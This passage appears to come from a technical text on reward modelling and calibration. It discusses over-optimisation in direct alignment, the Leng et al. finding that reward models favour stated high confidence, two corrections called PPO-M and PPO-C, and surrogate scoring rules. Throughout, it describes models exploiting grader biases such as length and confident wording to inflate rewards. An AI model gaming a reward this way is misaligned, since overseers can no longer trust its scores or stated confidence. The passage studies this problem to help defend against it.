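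Over-optimisation also occurs in training without a reward model. Tang and colleagues found the same rise and fall with all six of their losses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula above to models trained by direct methods, using GPT-4's preference for their responses over human-written ones as the true reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length, which models can exploit, changed the trade-off but did not remove over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Since GPT-4 makes its own errors as a grader, these win rates are a less certain measure of quality than the gold scores in a synthetic experiment.

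*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* argues that earlier work often takes the proxy as given, without considering how far a model can safely move for a given amount of preference data. Its theory treats the amount of preference data and the distance the model moves as separate budgets. The paper presents this as a step towards accurate scaling laws, so the 2022 curve still describes experiments more than it explains them.

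### Reward models that prefer high confidence

A reward model might favour confident wording regardless of quality. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* using RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. They added a prompt asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, and a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the responses. They chose high scores at random from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3.

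When two copies of a response differed only in this number, the reward models consistently scored the copy with the higher confidence above the other, even when the response was the worse one of its original pair. Giving the worse response a high number and the better one a low number also made the reward models score the worse one higher much more often. All the reward models in the study had this bias, though its strength varied. It was weaker without the prompt that explained the scale.

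The experiment isolates the effect of the number well, but it does not identify the source of the bias. Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets generally contain no stated confidences of this kind. The bias may come from judges who prefer confident language, which would be a judging error, or from reward models that generalised badly to an unfamiliar format, which would be a fitting error.

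Leng and colleagues then trained language models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows results for Llama3-8B when it answers without writing out its reasoning. In the third row, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts also asked the model for its confidence, and the reward model graded it. The last two rows add the corrections that Leng and colleagues propose.

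| Training | CommonsenseQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 71.8% | 0.21 | 0.59 | 41.1% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| PPO | 76.4% | 0.17 | 0.58 | 46.5% | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| PPO with confidence requests | 77.5% | 0.22 | 0.51 | 44.1% | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.12 | 0.56 | 47.0% | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.05 | 0.58 | 44.6% | 0.35 | 0.49 |

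Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but their results are mixed. For Llama3-8B, ordinary PPO lowered the ECE in 9 of 12 comparisons, largely because accuracy rose. The third row is better evidence that the bias matters. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By this calculation, average confidence on TruthfulQA was 0.87 before training, 0.89 after ordinary PPO, and 0.99 when the biased reward model graded stated confidences.

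### Two corrections and their incentives

PPO-M corrects the reward model by fine-tuning it on a preference dataset that contains a high-confidence and a low-confidence version of both responses in each pair. It uses logistic loss to train the model to score the better response higher when its confidence is high, and the worse response higher when its confidence is low. This doesn't require checking whether the responses are correct.

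PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward. It removes the stated confidence from the response, obtains the reward R for what remains, and uses

R + 2(R - average)(s - 0.5),

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and the average is a running mean of recent rewards.

Neither correction rewards honest probabilities. The PPO-C reward, like absolute error, is linear in s, so the best report is 1 if the expected reward is above average and 0 if it is below. PPO-M has a similar weakness. If a share p of similar responses are the better ones in their pairs, the reward model's best gap between the high-confidence and low-confidence versions is ln(p/(1 - p)), which favours the high-confidence version whenever p is above one half. The training examples also include no confidences between 4 and 6.

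The lower ECE in the table therefore comes mostly from lower confidence overall. On TruthfulQA, PPO-C had the lowest ECE, but its AUROC of 0.49 means that its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. PPO-M did better in some other comparisons. For example, when Mistral-7B wrote out its reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the AUROC was 0.60 with PPO-M and 0.52 with ordinary PPO.

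Adding the PPO-M terms to DPO's loss worked better. An existing DPO version of Mistral-7B had an ECE of 0.42 and an AUROC of 0.53 on the same problems. Further training on the new data with ordinary DPO changed these to 0.35 and 0.60, while training with the added terms changed them to 0.19 and 0.72. The corrections had little effect on general ability, though PPO-C's scores on two conversation benchmarks fell slightly as Leng and colleagues increased the weight of its adjustment. All these models had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

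### Scoring with a grader whose error rates are known

If a grader makes mistakes at known rates, a scoring rule can cancel them on average. Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, adapt a method for training classifiers on noisy labels. Let e₁ be the share of right answers that the grader rejects and e₀ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Let S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) be the scores that a proper rule gives to a stated confidence q when the answer is right and when it is wrong. The corrected scores are

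- if the grader accepts: [(1 - e₀) S(q, 1) - e₁ S(q, 0)]/(1 - e₁ - e₀);
- if the grader rejects: [(1 - e₁) S(q, 0) - e₀ S(q, 1)]/(1 - e₁ - e₀).

The grader in the earlier example rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, which lowered the best report from 0.9 to 0.815 under the ordinary Brier score. For a report of 0.9, the true Brier score is 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The corrected score is (0.95 × 0.01 - 0.1 × 0.81)/0.85 = -0.084 if the grader accepts the answer and (0.9 × 0.81 - 0.05 × 0.01)/0.85 = 0.857 if it rejects the answer.

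The grader accepts a right answer 90% of the time, so the average corrected score for a right answer is 0.9 × (-0.084) + 0.1 × 0.857 = 0.01. It accepts a wrong answer 5% of the time, so the average for a wrong answer is 0.05 × (-0.084) + 0.95 × 0.857 = 0.81. Apart from rounding, both match the true Brier scores. Reporting 0.9 then has an expected score of 0.090, and reporting 0.815 has one of 0.097. Lower is better, so the honest report of 0.9 again scores better.

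The correction makes individual scores noisier. In this example, their variance is 2.3 times that of the true Brier score, so an equally precise average needs 2.3 times as many graded answers. If the grader made each kind of error 30% of the time, the average would need about 16 times as many. When the two error rates add up to 1, the verdict contains no information about the answer and the formula divides by zero.

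### When the errors depend on the answer

The guarantee requires that, once we know whether an answer is right, the grader's verdict tells us nothing more about what the forecaster knew. A grader that favours certain styles violates this condition. Suppose the grader above accepts 5% of wrong answers when they are short but 40% when they are long and detailed. For a long answer with a 0.5 chance of being right, the chance of acceptance is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. The correction, which still assumes a rate of 5%, treats the answer as if its chance of being right were

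(0.65 - 0.05)/0.85 = 0.71.

The best confidence to report is therefore 0.71 instead of 0.5. If the reward also depends on correctness, as in rewards for stated confidence, this error also affects which answer the model learns to give. A short answer with a 0.6 chance of being right counts as 0.6, so training would favour the long answer, even though it is right less often.

Using an average error rate for both styles does not solve this, because it penalises short answers too much and long ones too little, and the average goes out of date as training makes long answers more common. Separate error rates for each style would work, but only for styles the developer has thought to measure. If the grader also responds to the stated confidence, as the reward models in Leng and colleagues' tests did, the error rates will change with that confidence, which the rule is supposed to keep honest.

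Often nobody knows the error rates in advance. Liu and colleagues show how to estimate them from the forecasters' own reports on many similar questions, given only which outcome is more common. On 14 datasets of human forecasts, the resulting scores reflected true accuracy better than scores from earlier methods that also lacked the true outcomes. But the method assumes that forecasters' information is independent given the true outcome. A panel of language models that share training data could easily make the same mistakes, and the method would count their agreement as evidence of accuracy.
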